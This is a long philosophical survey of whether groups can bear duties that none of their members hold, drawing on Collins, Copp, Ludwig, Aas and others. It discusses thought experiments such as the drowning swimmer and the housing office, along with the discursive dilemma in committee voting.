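# Group obligations that no member holds, and harmful claims made in the name of a group

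## What it means for a group to owe something

In moral philosophy, the topic of collective obligation concerns what groups ought to do, as distinct from what each person in them ought to do. It borders on the larger debate about collective responsibility, which concerns when groups deserve blame. People often speak of groups as having duties, and Stephanie Collins (2019) collects examples from the news in *The Tripartite Model*, the opening chapter of her book on group duties. The editors of a British newspaper wrote in 2019 that Britain has a moral duty to give safe harbour to more people fleeing conflicts. Ban Ki-moon, speaking as UN Secretary-General in 2012, said that the international community had a duty to stop the bloodshed in Syria. No single Briton can provide Britain's safe harbour, and no single state can bring peace to Syria. So either a group owes these things, or the sentences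 loosely describe what particular people and states owe. Collectivists hold that some group duties do not reduce to duties of individuals, while individualists hold that all group duties do. The question comes up for companies, governments and crowds, and lately for AI programs that work in large numbers or speak as several characters at once.

### Two people and a heavy swimmer

Ben and Laura are strangers on an otherwise empty beach. A man is drowning, and he is too heavy for either of them to pull in alone, but they could do it together. Ben knows that Laura will not help.

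It is usually assumed that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If so, Ben has no duty to rescue the man, because he cannot bring him in while Laura is unwilling to help. He may still have a duty to try, to argue with Laura, or to run for a phone. Laura cannot rescue the man alone either. Yet "they ought to rescue him" still sounds true. The sentence has two readings. On the distributive reading, each of them ought to rescue the man, just as "they ought to wear sunscreen" means that each of them ought to wear it. On the collective reading, the two of them ought to rescue him together, which does not imply that either ought to do so alone. In this case the distributive reading is false, but the collective one can still be true.

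Suppose the collective reading is right. Ben and Laura still need to know what each of them should do. As Schulz (2023) says in *So What's My Part?*, sometimes each of us ought to do something individually because of what we ought to do together. Such a duty, usually a duty to do one's part, is a member duty. But Ben's part is useless without Laura's. *Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that an account of member duties has to cover what people should do when they cannot do their part because others will not do theirs, and that a reasonable belief that the others will hold back does not settle the matter. If so, Ben is not excused merely because he has good reason to expect Laura to refuse.

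### Duty, responsibility and liability

A duty, or obligation, is something an agent morally ought to do. Collins distinguishes duties from mere reasons, which are easy to come by. For example, she says she has some reason to eat your car, since it contains iron. A duty carries a presumption that the agent will comply, which only special circumstances can defeat.

Philosophers distinguish a pro tanto duty, which has real weight but can be outweighed, from an all-things-considered duty, which is what remains after every relevant consideration has been weighed. Suppose Ben had promised to meet his sister at noon. The promise gives him a pro tanto duty to leave the beach, but the duty to help the drowning man outweighs it, so all things considered Ben ought to stay and do what he can. On Collins's account, the overridden duty still matters, and it is appropriate for Ben to feel regret at having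 let his sister down.

Responsibility, in the sense that matters for this dispute, is being properly open to blame or praise for something done or left undone. It concerns past conduct, whereas a duty concerns what should be done in the future. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) also describes a "forward looking" responsibility, which is a duty to remedy a harm and keep it from happening again. Liability is legal responsibility, and it can exist without moral responsibility, as when a company has to pay for an employee's mistake although nobody who ran the company did anything blameworthy.

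Collins gives a reason to doubt that an agent has a duty to do something exactly when the agent would be to blame for not doing it. Suppose someone pours what she reasonably believes to be gin into a friend's glass, but it is poison. She has broken a duty not to poison her friend. A bystander who knew the facts could rightly have knocked the glass out of her hand, and she ought to apologise afterwards, but she is not to blame. Collins calls this an objective duty, meaning one that depends on the facts and not on what the agent believes or has evidence for. A group can also break an objective duty without being to blame, as when a drug company ships a contaminated batch after every reasonable test has come back clean.

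*On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) argues that a group can be to blame even when it has broken no duty. People may break duties that each of them has, or that they share, and the result may be a wrong for which only the group is responsible. The paper therefore rejects the natural view, which it labels Type-Symmetry, that responsibility of a given type requires the breach of an all-things-considered duty of the same type. On that view, a group can be to blame as a group only if it has broken a duty that it had as a group.

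Suppose thirty households each pour a little solvent down the drain and the stream dies, though no household's share alone would have killed a fish. Each household broke a duty of its own, but none of them killed the stream, and its death doesn't divide neatly into thirty parts. If anyone is to blame for the death, and not just for pouring solvent, it is the thirty together. This would be group blame without a broken group duty, since we need not suppose that the thirty ever had a joint duty. An individualist will answer that thirty small faults and one bad result completely describe what happened. The case for group blame therefore depends on whether blame for the stream is something more than the thirty households' separate blame.

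Collins has another reason for separating duty from blame: the two may be distributed differently among a group's members. A member's share of the blame plausibly depends on what she contributed to the wrong, while her share of a duty might depend instead on how much power she has in the group.

### Which groups can bear duties

Collins sorts every group into one of three kinds. A collective has a group-level procedure for making decisions. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. Any other collection of agents is a combination. She holds that only collectives can bear duties in their own right.

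Collectives can be small and informal. The United Kingdom is one, with its parliament, ministries and courts, but so are three friends at the beach who decide where to have lunch by talking until nobody objects. Collins sets three conditions for being a collective. Each member must be committed, at least tacitly, to going along with the group's decisions, though this commitment can sometimes give way, as when a citizen breaks a law. The group's decisions must derive from what the members do (voting, speaking up, deferring) but be reached by a different process from the one any member uses to make up her own mind. And carrying out the decisions must require actions by members that also count as the group's actions. For example, when a biology teacher who does not believe in evolution teaches it because the state has put it on the curriculum, the lesson is her action, but it cannot be explained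 without mentioning the state.

Because a group's view must come from a separate process, it can differ from the views of its members. Suppose each of the three friends wants to please the other two but guesses wrongly what they would like, and they all end up eating pizza, which none of them wanted. Collins concludes that the group preferred pizza. The mechanism is general and works just as well in a cabinet or a company board.

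This is roughly what philosophers mean by a group agent, which is a group with a procedure for forming judgments and goals and for acting on them. The procedure need not be perfectly rational, but it has to keep the group's decisions more or less consistent over time. Whether a group agent is also a *moral* agent is a separate question. Hedahl (2013) argues in *The collective fallacy* that people infer the second from the first too quickly, since even if a group of moral agents can act intentionally as a group, it does not follow that the group is itself a moral agent with respect to that action. Collins avoids this inference by also requiring that the procedure be able to take moral considerations into account, but she thinks that almost every group with a decision procedure meets this requirement. Others have thought that no group does, including R. S. Downie, who held in 1969, as quoted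 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that collectives make no moral choices and so have no moral faults.

Members of a coalition must hold their shared goal openly, although they need not know who all the other members are. Environmentalists form a coalition, and so do conservatives in different countries who belong to no common party. The members must also have exactly the same goal. Two tennis players who each want to win do not, because each wants a different person to win, though they do share the goal of playing tennis. Bankers likewise may not be a coalition if each cares only about his own bank. Combinations are all the remaining groups, such as humanity, the people in this pub, or "me, you, and Shakespeare". Collins also counts the international community as a combination, reading Ban as addressing a collection of states rather than the UN as an organisation.

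Collins thinks it is a category error to say that a coalition or a combination has a duty, though such talk makes sense as shorthand for duties that the members have individually, which she calls coordination duties. Gendreau (2020), in *Group Duties*, a review of Collins's book, gives the principle that when no other group is better placed to meet a moral demand, each member has a duty to be responsive to the others, with a view to bringing about the outcome or forming a collective that could.

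On Collins's account, Ben and Laura are a combination, since they have no procedure and Laura is not disposed to work with Ben. The pair therefore owes the swimmer nothing. Laura has a duty to respond to Ben and breaks it by refusing. Ben has the same duty towards Laura, but if he has done everything he can to persuade her, he may have broken no duty. If they had come to the beach as friends who decide things by talking them over, they would probably have been a collective, and the collective could have had a duty to save the man. Each would then have had what Collins calls a membership duty, a duty to act within one's role so that the collective does what it ought to do.

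That is a large moral difference to base on whether two people had earlier agreed about lunch. Collins argues in defence that a duty is something to take into account when deciding what to do, so only something that can make decisions can have one. Her critics reply that people can reason about what "we" should do even without a group-level procedure for making decisions.

### A strong claim and a weak one

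"A group can have a duty that no member has" can mean two things, and much of the dispute depends on which one a philosopher means.

The strong claim is that a group can have a duty when no member has any related duty, not even an outweighed one. The weak claim is that a group can have a duty when no member has that same duty all things considered. On the weak claim, members may still have duties to contribute, or a pro tanto duty to do the same thing that is outweighed.

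Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, distinguishes strong and weak versions of the thesis in terms of responsibility, using definitions from the philosopher David Copp. An agent is pro tanto responsible for an act when there is a moral basis for blame or praise that would be sufficient if there were no excuse or justification. On the strong version, a group can be responsible all things considered even though no member is even pro tanto responsible. On the weak version, some members are pro tanto responsible, but each has an excuse or justification that the group lacks. For example, suppose a clinic owes its patients a doctor tonight, but the only doctor on the rota has a child in intensive care. She is justified in staying away, but the clinic has no such justification and still owes its patients a doctor.

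Copp argues for both claims. Botting accepts the weak one and rejects the strong one. He thinks the weak claim is compatible with individualism, because we can still analyse statements about the group into statements about its members, provided we look at all their related duties and not just the one the group has. Collins disagrees with him about individualism, since she thinks the duties of states and companies are irreducible. But she also thinks that whenever a collective has a duty, each of its members has a membership duty, so her collectives are not examples of the strong claim either.

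The swimmer example supports at most the weak claim. If Ben and Laura together have a duty to save the man, neither has that duty alone, which is enough for the weak claim. The strong claim would require a version in which neither of them ought to do anything about him, not even shout to the other, and it is hard to see why we would then still say that the pair ought to save him.

The weaker claim matters too, because outweighed duties are enough to produce a responsibility gap, an outcome that calls for blame although nobody can properly blame any individual for it. If every member had a good excuse, no member is to blame. Blaming a group need not excuse its members, however. De Haan (2023), discussing the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes corporate responsibility as an additional level of responsibility that leaves room for blaming the people involved for what they did.

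### Groups that only seem to exist

So far the groups have all been made up of real people. Now suppose that a letter signed by the Mill Lane Residents' Association goes round a village, saying that "we" have learned that a local builder steals from his customers. The accusation is false. One resident wrote the letter and designed the letterhead. The association has never met and nobody else has joined it.

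The Mill Lane association is an apparent group, meaning something that presents itself as a group with its own view, or that people take for one, but that lacks the members, procedure or authorised speaker such a group would need. Mill Lane does have residents, and they make up a combination, but none of them has committed to abiding by the association's decisions, and it has not made any. Since the association does not exist, it does not owe the builder an apology, and the resident who wrote the letter owes it instead.

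Collins allows that a group can be a collective even if its whole decision procedure is in the leader's head, so being run by one person is not what disqualifies the association. As Gendreau reports the conditions, the members must be committed to the procedure and able to leave, and the leader must be thinking about what to do as leader and not about her own interests. So if forty households had joined, were content to let the founder decide, and could resign whenever they liked, there would be a real group on Mill Lane. Gendreau worries that these conditions are vague about how much the members have to know. If the founder in fact decides by rolling dice, and the members would leave if they found out, it is doubtful that they have committed themselves to anything. Even a real association might not have authorised this letter, but that is a question about spokespersons more than about groups.

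The village will very likely still be angry at the association, or will believe the accusation more readily because forty households seem to stand behind it. Why people react this way is a psychological question about the effects of letterheads and the word "we", and answering it takes different evidence from showing that they are right. Philosophers have sometimes used the fact that people blame groups as evidence that groups can be blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cooper defended collective responsibility in 1968 partly by pointing out that we do blame collectives, and Deborah Tollefsen has argued that our anger and resentment towards groups are not simply mistaken. But Cooper conceded that both our language and our blaming attitudes might be misguided. They are misguided on Mill Lane because there is no group for the villagers to resent, though their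 resentment may be just as sincere as resentment towards a real company.

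## Arguments from cases: can a group have a duty that no member has?

The Mill Lane association owed the builder nothing because there was no association. Now take a group that certainly exists, with an office, a staff and a budget, and suppose that it has done something wrong although nobody on the staff has. The philosopher David Copp argued in two articles, from 2006 and 2007, that this can happen, and that when it does we learn something about what groups are. Ludwig (2007), in *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents*, sets out Copp's reasoning in three steps:

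1. Some groups really are to blame for something, or really owe something, when it would be a mistake to assign any related blame or obligation to their members.
2. If that is so, those groups are agents in their own right, over and above their members.
3. Therefore those groups are agents in their own right.

Copp calls premise 1 the Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis. Taken literally, it is the strong claim, but Copp also defends a more modest version, in which members still have pro tanto duties to do their parts. The distinction matters because most of the cases below support at most one of the two versions.

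### Blameless staff, blameworthy office

Copp has two general arguments for premise 1, but he relies mainly on cases. As Ludwig describes them, the members are blameless because they followed procedures appropriate to their part, had an excuse, or had a personal duty that overrode what they owed as members.

An invented case follows the pattern of the blameless procedure. A tenant phones a city housing office to say that she has had headaches all week. Following his manual, the clerk refers her to a doctor and doesn't log the call, because he is supposed to log only faults in the building. The inspector knows from a circular that boilers of a certain make can leak carbon monoxide, and that he should check them if tenants complain of headaches. He hasn't heard of any headaches, and her flat isn't on his list. The finance officer pays for every repair the inspector requests. Four days later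 the tenant is in hospital. Each official did the job properly, and none of them knew enough to suspect the boiler. But the office owed her a safe boiler, and the clerk and the inspector together had the information needed to find the leak. If Copp is right, we may blame the office without blaming anyone in it.

The clinic whose doctor stays with her sick child fits the pattern of the overriding personal duty. Suppose the clinic had also arranged a substitute, whose father is dying that night. The clinic has no child or father, so neither doctor's reason for staying away seems to cancel the clinic's duty to provide a doctor.

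This case supports only the modest version, and even that support is insecure. The clinic can do what it supposedly ought to only if one of the doctors does what he or she ought not to. Copp could accept this and say that the clinic and its doctors have different things to weigh. But imagine the clinic's manager deciding whether to order the doctor in. A decent manager lets her stay with her child, sends the patients to the next town by ambulance, and apologises. If that is the right decision for the clinic, its duty to provide a doctor was itself outweighed. The apology doesn't settle the matter in Copp's favour, because people also apologise for failing in duties that something more important outweighed.

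### Ludwig's diagnoses

Ludwig argues that Copp's cases do not establish premise 1. He thinks that when we feel inclined to blame a group but none of its members, we have made one or more of a handful of mistakes. All of these mistakes are possible in the housing office case.

Several people can each be partly responsible for what a group did, so we may have been wrong to conclude that only the group is responsible just because no one person is fully responsible. We may also have been looking at the wrong people. The story mentions the clerk, the inspector and the finance officer, but not whoever wrote the manual that kept news of headaches from reaching the one person who needed it. We may have misunderstood what the individuals had committed themselves to. Perhaps the inspector had taken responsibility for the tenants' safety, not just for checking a list of flats. We may have mistaken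 a mitigating factor for an excuse. If the clerk had forty callers waiting, his failure to ask a second question is less bad, but he may still be somewhat to blame. Finally, we may have confused moral blame with criticism of someone's conduct in light of all her reasons, moral or not, as when we let the clerk off because he would have lost his job for breaking the manual's rules.

None of this shows that premise 1 is false. A defender can repair the case, for example by stipulating that the author of the manual consulted everyone she should have and that the clerk did ask a second question. But each repair also makes the office look less blameworthy. If we could not reasonably have expected anyone to design a better manual, it is less clear that we can reasonably expect the office to have had one.

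The defender's best argument rests on the scattered evidence. If the office is an agent, arguably it had both the phone log and the circular, and so had evidence of the leak that no person in it had. This would be a real difference between the office and its staff, and none of Ludwig's diagnoses obviously explains it away. But the argument helps only if we already think an office can have evidence. Someone who thinks that only people have evidence will say that the office contained two documents and that nobody had read both.

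That is also a reason to doubt that Copp's argument could persuade anyone who did not already believe in group agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jan Narveson holds that only individuals can be moral agents, and so only they can literally bear full responsibility. He can accept premise 2 and argue that, since the office is not an agent, it can't be to blame in the way premise 1 requires.

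Collectivists need not accept premise 2 either. Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, thinks that groups can have obligations without being agents, so finding that a group has a duty shows nothing about whether it is an agent. De Haan, by contrast, argues in *In Defense of the Moral Agency Principle* that only moral agents can have moral duties. He derives this from what he takes to be the best theory of reasons, and adds that without this requirement we would have no principled way of saying which things can have duties. If he is right, premise 2 is true at least of duties, and the whole argument depends on premise 1.

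De Haan does not side with Narveson, though. In another paper he complains that both sides in this dispute take the best theory of individual responsibility and then ask whether groups meet its exact conditions. He would still start from individuals, but he would let clear cases of group responsibility count as evidence about what responsibility requires. He and Frank Hindriks also defend a counterpart of Copp's thesis for praise, according to which a collective can have a good motive that none of its members has. Suppose a firm compensates flood victims because its charter commits it to helping them, while every director votes for the payment to protect her bonus. Ludwig's list does not neatly apply to this example, because nobody in it has an excuse that we might overlook. But the example does not show that a group can have a duty that no member has, since the directors may well have had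 a duty to vote as they did.

Copp answered Ludwig and another critic, Seumas Miller, in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012). He wrote there that members should do their part "as appropriate" in getting their groups to meet the groups' duties, a phrase that has since been taken up elsewhere. If a group's duty always gives its members some related duty of this kind, the strong claim is false.

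### Collins: somebody failed somewhere

In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* (2017), Collins argues that a group agent's duty is not a collection of its members' duties, but that whenever the group fails in its duty, some member has at some point failed in their own. Neither Copp nor Ludwig quite holds this position.

Collins argues for the irreducible part with the example of a team of lifeguards. A rescue needs several people in different roles, with careful timing. If the same people ran into the sea without a plan, they would almost certainly fail, because nobody would know which part to take. The team has assigned roles and back-ups beforehand, so if Sandra doesn't drag the boat to the water, Sandy will. The team therefore controls whether someone drags the boat, but not who does. Collins calls this structural control. No individual lifeguard has it, so the duty to exercise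 it must be the team's.

She also argues from the fact that members come and go. If her university has a duty to divest from fossil fuels, it keeps that duty when a lecturer retires and a new one arrives, even though the people with related duties have changed. The university's duty therefore can't be identical to the duties of any particular set of people.

An individualist could reply that it is people who make plans and arrange back-ups. On this view, someone should draw up the lifeguards' rota, the others should learn it, and whoever holds the post next should keep it going. Collins has to say that the team's control over the rescue is the kind a duty requires, and she acknowledges that she is assuming this. The lifeguard example shows that organisation gives people abilities they would lack as a crowd, but it doesn't settle whether organisation also creates a new bearer of duties.

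On her account, members' duties go well beyond their job descriptions. Members should use their roles to get the group to assign tasks that would probably be enough to meet its duty, and they should carry out any such tasks they are given. A lecturer's contract doesn't mention divestment, but if her university ought to divest, she has a pro tanto duty to use her position to push for it. But suppose the lecturer could win over a rival university by promising its vice-chancellor to ruin her own university's student ratings with terrible teaching. Perhaps she ought to do even that, but it would not be a membership duty, because she would be betraying her role rather than using it.

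Collins then lists ways members can fail. They can be careless or malicious. The people who set up the group can leave out back-ups and checks. And a member can reasonably but wrongly believe that doing her part would be pointless. In Collins's example, Starbucks has a duty to see that its coffee growers earn a decent wage, and an executive called Sam does nothing because she reasonably expects her colleagues to do nothing, when in fact they would have joined in. According to Collins, Sam has broken a duty but is not to blame, like the woman who mistook poison for gin.

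Because members can fail in all these ways, it is hard to find a group failure that involves no member's failure. The clinic case is consistent with Collins's view, because the doctor who stayed with her child failed to discharge a pro tanto membership duty, though with full justification. Collins even says that Copp may be right that a group can have a duty all things considered when its members have only pro tanto duties.

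The housing office is a harder test of Collins's view. The clerk, the inspector and the finance officer all used their roles properly, so she would turn to the author of the manual. If the author should have made sure that health complaints reached the inspector, then the author is the member who failed. But Collins concedes that expecting founders to provide for everything that might happen would be too demanding. If nobody could reasonably have demanded a better manual, she says, the group had no duty to do better, because ought implies can. Similarly, if her lungs cannot carry her through a 100-kilometre run today, she has no duty to run it, however valuable the run would be.

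This leaves a gap, because "ought implies can" rules out only duties to do the impossible, not duties that demand too much. Suppose the author could have caught the flaw by giving up every evening for a year to compare the manual with the circulars. Nobody may require that of her, but she was able to do it, and so the office was able to have a better manual. An office of forty people might also be required to take on a burden that no one of them is required to take on alone. Then the office has failed, but it is unclear that anyone in it has. Collins could reply that somebody should at least have proposed sharing the work, since putting things on the agenda is part of what members owe. That is a good answer if somebody had a reason to think of it. If nobody did, we still have to ask whether the office had one.

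Collins treats mutual mistrust in the same way. Frank Jackson imagined commuters who all drive at 80 when it would be safer for everyone to drive at 60. If any one of them slowed down, the rest would overtake, which would be even more dangerous. Thomas Smith added an intercom over which the drivers can talk for ten minutes, and stipulated that nobody would believe anyone's promise to slow down. Smith concludes that the drivers as a group do wrong although no individual driver does. Collins makes them employees of a delivery company, so that they form a group agent, and asks why they don't trust one another. The managers probably failed to build trust, which is a membership failure. If the managers could not have built it, the company could not have got its drivers to slow down, so it had no duty to.

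It is hard to see what could count against a position with both of these answers available, and Collins does not claim to have proved it. She also treats reasonable false beliefs inconsistently. Sam's mistake about her colleagues excuses her, but she and the company still have their duties, and both fail to meet them. In the apparent counterexamples, including the voting paradoxes, Collins holds that beliefs of this kind prevent the group from having a duty at all. Either treatment protects her conclusion, but they can't both be right about Sam, who was able to do her part and only thought there was no point.

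### Strangers

Virginia Held argued in a 1970 paper that even a random collection of individuals, which lacks the decision procedure a company or clinic has, can be morally responsible. In her best-known example, the passengers in a subway car watch one man strangle another, though a few of them together could easily have stopped him. She argued that when any reasonable person can see what needs doing, we may hold the passengers responsible as a collection for not doing it. When it isn't obvious and someone has to choose among several plans, we may still hold them responsible for not forming a group that could choose.

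The example is persuasive, but an individualist can easily describe it as a case in which each passenger ought to have stood up and called on the others to help, but sat still instead. A collectivist therefore has to show that the group's duty explains something that the passengers' individual duties don't.

Wringe thinks that the group's duty explains the individual duties. Suppose that some people on a beach can save a swimmer only by forming a human chain. One woman's part is to wade in and grip a stranger's wrist, which achieves nothing by itself. On Wringe's view, she ought to do it because the group ought to save the swimmer. The collectives he has in mind are often small and loosely organized. They include the people who work in one office, the inhabitants of a village, and the witnesses of the murder of Kitty Genovese, though he doesn't think that just any set of people can have obligations.

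Wringe describes an everyday situation and asks what a thoughtful person with no interest in philosophy would say needs doing. Such a person would talk about what "they" ought to do, and Wringe argues that we should take this at face value. He admits that what people say may be inconsistent, and may even reflect their moral corruption. So his case depends mainly on using a group duty to explain what individuals should do. Collins has a competing explanation, in which the woman should grip the stranger's wrist because saving the swimmer is important and the people on the beach can do it together. This explanation involves no group duty, and for rescues it seems enough. Wringe's would have a clearer advantage where no valuable result is at stake, for instance if several people had jointly promised something trivial.

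Although Wringe rejects the reduction of group duties to individual ones, he holds that collective obligations supervene on individual ones, which means that two possible worlds can't differ in what groups owe unless they also differ in what individuals owe. He has also proposed that if a group has an all-things-considered duty, then each member has a pro tanto duty to do any action of hers that is part of some way of fulfilling it. So Wringe does not hold the strong claim, even though he thinks that groups that aren't agents can have duties.

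### What each stranger owes

In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Sean Aas asks what must be true of a group's members if the group has a duty, then uses the answer to determine which groups have duties.

Holly Lawford-Smith suggested in 2012 that members must do their part unless they reasonably believe that too few of the others will do theirs. The exception covers cases like that of a towing company's driver, who shouldn't hitch up a car if the owner hasn't provided anywhere to tow it. If the duty instead depended on whether the others actually did their parts, employees who didn't care about their jobs would excuse one another. Under Lawford-Smith's condition, a member who doesn't bother to find out what the others will do isn't excused, because she has no belief that too few will do their part.

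Aas answers with a case about the bodyguards of the emperor Caligula. Only the guards can remove him, they can do it only by killing him, and no guard can do it alone. They are watched and can't conspire. Each guard thinks the others may well be decent men who would join in, but he can't be sure, and a failed attempt would end horribly for whoever started it. It is not plausible that any one guard has a duty to strike first. Yet none of them can reasonably believe the others would refuse, so on Lawford-Smith's account every guard is breaking a duty. Aas thinks a guard who is ready to act has done nothing wrong, and that the guards together ought to kill the emperor.

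Uncertainty alone doesn't clear them either. Suppose that some of the guards are secretly cowards who would falter once the attempt began. They are just as uncertain about their fellows as the brave guards are, and just as reasonably, but they are failing in their duty because they aren't ready. Aas's full formula for what a member owes is therefore:

O[ PART or (UNCERTAIN and PREP(not UNCERTAIN, PART)) ]

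Here O means "it is obligatory that". The formula requires each member either to do her part, or to be reasonably uncertain that the others will do theirs while being prepared to act if she becomes sure that they will. Aas then shortens it to O[ PREP(not UNCERTAIN, PART) ], a duty to be prepared to do one's part once one is sufficiently sure of the others. The shorter duty covers nearly everything in the longer one, because someone who is prepared, is sure of the others and is able to act will act. An exception is a striking tow-truck driver who hands over his keys only to avoid being sacked, and so does his part without being willing to. Aas thinks such cases could only increase the number of groups that have duties.

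For a group to have a duty, each member must have a duty to be ready to act, and it must be reasonably likely that they would act if they were all ready. Aas argues that these two conditions are enough. On this view, the people on the beach ought, as a group, to save the swimmer as soon as each of them ought to be willing to help and their willingness would probably lead to a rescue. In a 2013 article about the same case, Collins held that the strangers first have individual duties to organise themselves, and that the group has a duty only once they have done so.

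A defender of the beachgoers' group duty can say that they don't need a committee to think as a group. Each can ask what would be best for *us* to do and then do her share, which philosophers call team reasoning. Collins replies that she can also work out what her dog ought to do from the dog's point of view, and that this doesn't give the dog a duty. In her view, each beachgoer thinks separately about what "we" should do, and the group makes no decision that a duty could guide. The analogy is not quite fair, since beachgoers understand duties and dogs don't, but this difference shows only that each beachgoer can have duties, which Collins never denied.

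De Haan has a different objection to team reasoning, which the case of Ben and Laura can illustrate. If their duty to save the drowning man depends on both being willing, Laura cancels it just by being unwilling, which is the wrong result. If it doesn't depend on that, Ben may reason that *they* ought to pull the man in, that swimming out is his share, and that he should therefore swim out. But Laura will stay on the sand, and Ben may drown too if he attempts the rescue alone. Aas's account seems to avoid this objection, because the pair's duty depends on what would happen if both were ready, and it requires only that Ben be ready.

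On Aas's view the pair owes the man a rescue, which Collins denies. Both agree that Laura breaks a duty of her own and that Ben need not have broken any. The two philosophers disagree only about whether Ben and Laura did anything wrong together. That makes little practical difference on the beach, but it might matter later if someone asks whether the pair owes the man's family an apology.

A more practical disagreement concerns the German army under Hitler. As Aas reports her, Lawford-Smith denies that the army had a duty to assassinate Hitler, because it was not able to: in the prevailing mistrust, too few officers could signal that they were willing. Her argument would also exempt any crowd whose members have no way of finding out about one another. Aas agrees that the army had no such duty if the obstacle was insuperable, but questions whether it was. The officers might have been able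 to communicate if they had given up some old ideas about honour and been readier to lie to the secret police, and then the army could have acted. So whether the army had the duty depends at least as much on facts about the secret police and the officers' habits as on the philosophy of groups.

### Blame without a shared duty

Niels de Haan's *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* distinguishes four types of duty and responsibility in collective settings. It argues that one type can exist without another even in a group that isn't an agent, such as the thirty households who poured solvent down their drains. This offers a way to blame strangers collectively without attributing a collective duty to them.

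The argument fits his defence of the Moral Agency Principle. On his view, thirty households can't have a duty as a group because they are not a moral agent, but their responsibility for the stream doesn't require a group duty. It is fair to ask why responsibility should be less demanding than duty in this respect. If a group can't have a duty because it can't consider reasons, it can't consider our reproaches either. One possible answer is that blaming the thirty is a way of holding thirty people, each of whom can consider a reproach, answerable for a result that none of them produced alone. An individualist could accept this answer almost as worded.

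### Which premise to give up

None of these cases clearly supports the strong claim. Each beachgoer and each guard has a duty to be ready, and the clinic's doctors have pro tanto duties that something else outweighed. If these groups have duties at all, their cases support the weak claim, which Botting thinks an individualist can accept. The solvent case concerns blame, not group duties. The housing office comes closest to the strong claim, but only if it had evidence, or ought to have borne a cost, that gave none of its members a reason to act differently. Otherwise, someone there should have spoken up or written a better manual, and so had a related duty.

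A philosopher who holds the strong claim must therefore give up the idea that a group's duty always gives some member something to do. That is a lot to give up, because groups act only through their members, and a duty that gave no member anything to do would be pointless. Anyone who says that strangers on a beach have a duty as a group must either deny, as Wringe does, that only moral agents have duties, or say, as Aas does, that the strangers are already an agent in some minimal sense. Collins accepts that only agents have duties, so she denies that the beachgoers have a joint duty. To keep her claim that some member always fails, she also needs "ought implies can" to apply to tasks that are too demanding as well as to impossible ones. A strict individualist like Narveson cannot take "they ought to rescue him" literally, and must say of the tenant in hospital that either some particular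 person is to blame or nobody is.

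## Formal results: how votes and rules leave no one responsible

Three people using an ordinary majority vote can reach a group judgment that none of them holds. This is much easier to show than that the housing office had evidence nobody on its staff had, which is open to dispute.

### Three votes on a warning

At a water company, a committee of three decides when to warn the public about a reservoir. The company's rules require a warning if and only if three conditions hold: a certain bacterium is in the water, there is enough of it to be dangerous, and a warning would help people protect themselves. The members, Priya, Tom and Rosa, have read the same reports and reached different but reasonable views.

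| | Is it in the water? | Is it dangerous? | Would a warning help? | Is a warning due? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rosa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

Each member rejects a different one of the three conditions, so each thinks no warning is due. Yet every condition passes by two votes to one. If the committee votes on the conditions and then applies the rule, it issues a warning that all three members think is a mistake. If it votes directly on whether to warn, it unanimously decides not to, which contradicts the majority views on the conditions.

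Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In the usual version, a court of three judges votes on only two conditions, and one judge accepts the verdict that those votes imply, whereas no one accepts it when there are three conditions.

A company might still have good reason to vote on each condition separately, even though this procedure can overrule everyone. Suppose each member is right about each condition 80% of the time, independently of the others. When a warning is due, voting on the conditions produces one about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% for voting directly on the warning. When exactly one condition fails, voting on the conditions gives a false alarm about 8% of the time, compared with 4.5% for voting directly. A company that fears an outbreak much more than a false alarm should probably vote on the conditions.

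The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a method turns members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into judgments of the group. If it must handle any consistent views the members might have, count the members equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only their answers to that question, it can't always give the group complete and consistent judgments. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes give up one of these requirements. For instance, it can let its answers on the three conditions determine its answer on the warning, which then isn't determined by what its members think about the warning. List and Pettit take this as a reason to regard such a group as an agent in its own right, although they don't think there is anything in it besides people and procedures.

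### Pettit's deficit

Suppose the committee votes on the conditions and issues the warning, which turns out to be needless. A hospital moves its patients, and one of them dies on the way. Each committee member can truthfully say they answered every question honestly and thought no warning was due. Pettit argued in 2007 that holding only individuals responsible in cases like this leaves a deficit, because there is more to answer for than the individuals can answer for. Holding the group responsible as well makes up the difference. He also worried that people would otherwise have an incentive to do harm through groups, arranging things so that none of them was fully to blame.

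Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, report that Pettit calls this a "problem of no hands". It contrasts with Dennis Thompson's older "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people contributed. Braham and van Hees think both writers reach their conclusions too quickly, mainly because of a mistake of method.

The table shows how a group can reach a judgment that no member holds, but Pettit needs further premises to show that a group can have a duty that no member has. If duties depend on the facts, as with the poisoned gin, then whether anyone ought to warn the public depends on the bacteria, not the votes. If duties depend on evidence, we need a reason to think that the committee's evidence is the tally of votes rather than the reports that all three members read. The tally is also evidence for the members. Once Priya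 hears that both of her colleagues think a warning would help, perhaps she should reconsider.

Even if the committee did acquire a duty to warn the public when the third condition passed, its members would have a related duty, presumably to sign the warning, because they accepted the rule. The case therefore supports at most the weak claim, according to which members still have related duties.

Some individualists deny that there is any deficit of responsibility. They argue that people must take more care when they act in groups because they can do more damage than they could alone. A resident can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk from her own tap, but someone who decides for two million taps should expect about two people to fall ill. On this view, members with enough knowledge and authority also have duties as caretakers of the group's rules, much as the owner of a dangerous dog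 has to keep it on a lead. So we should ask who decided that the committee would vote without discussing the reports, and why nobody could call for a second look. This resembles Ludwig's advice to look for the author of the manual, but adds a reason why the author has stronger duties than she would have elsewhere.

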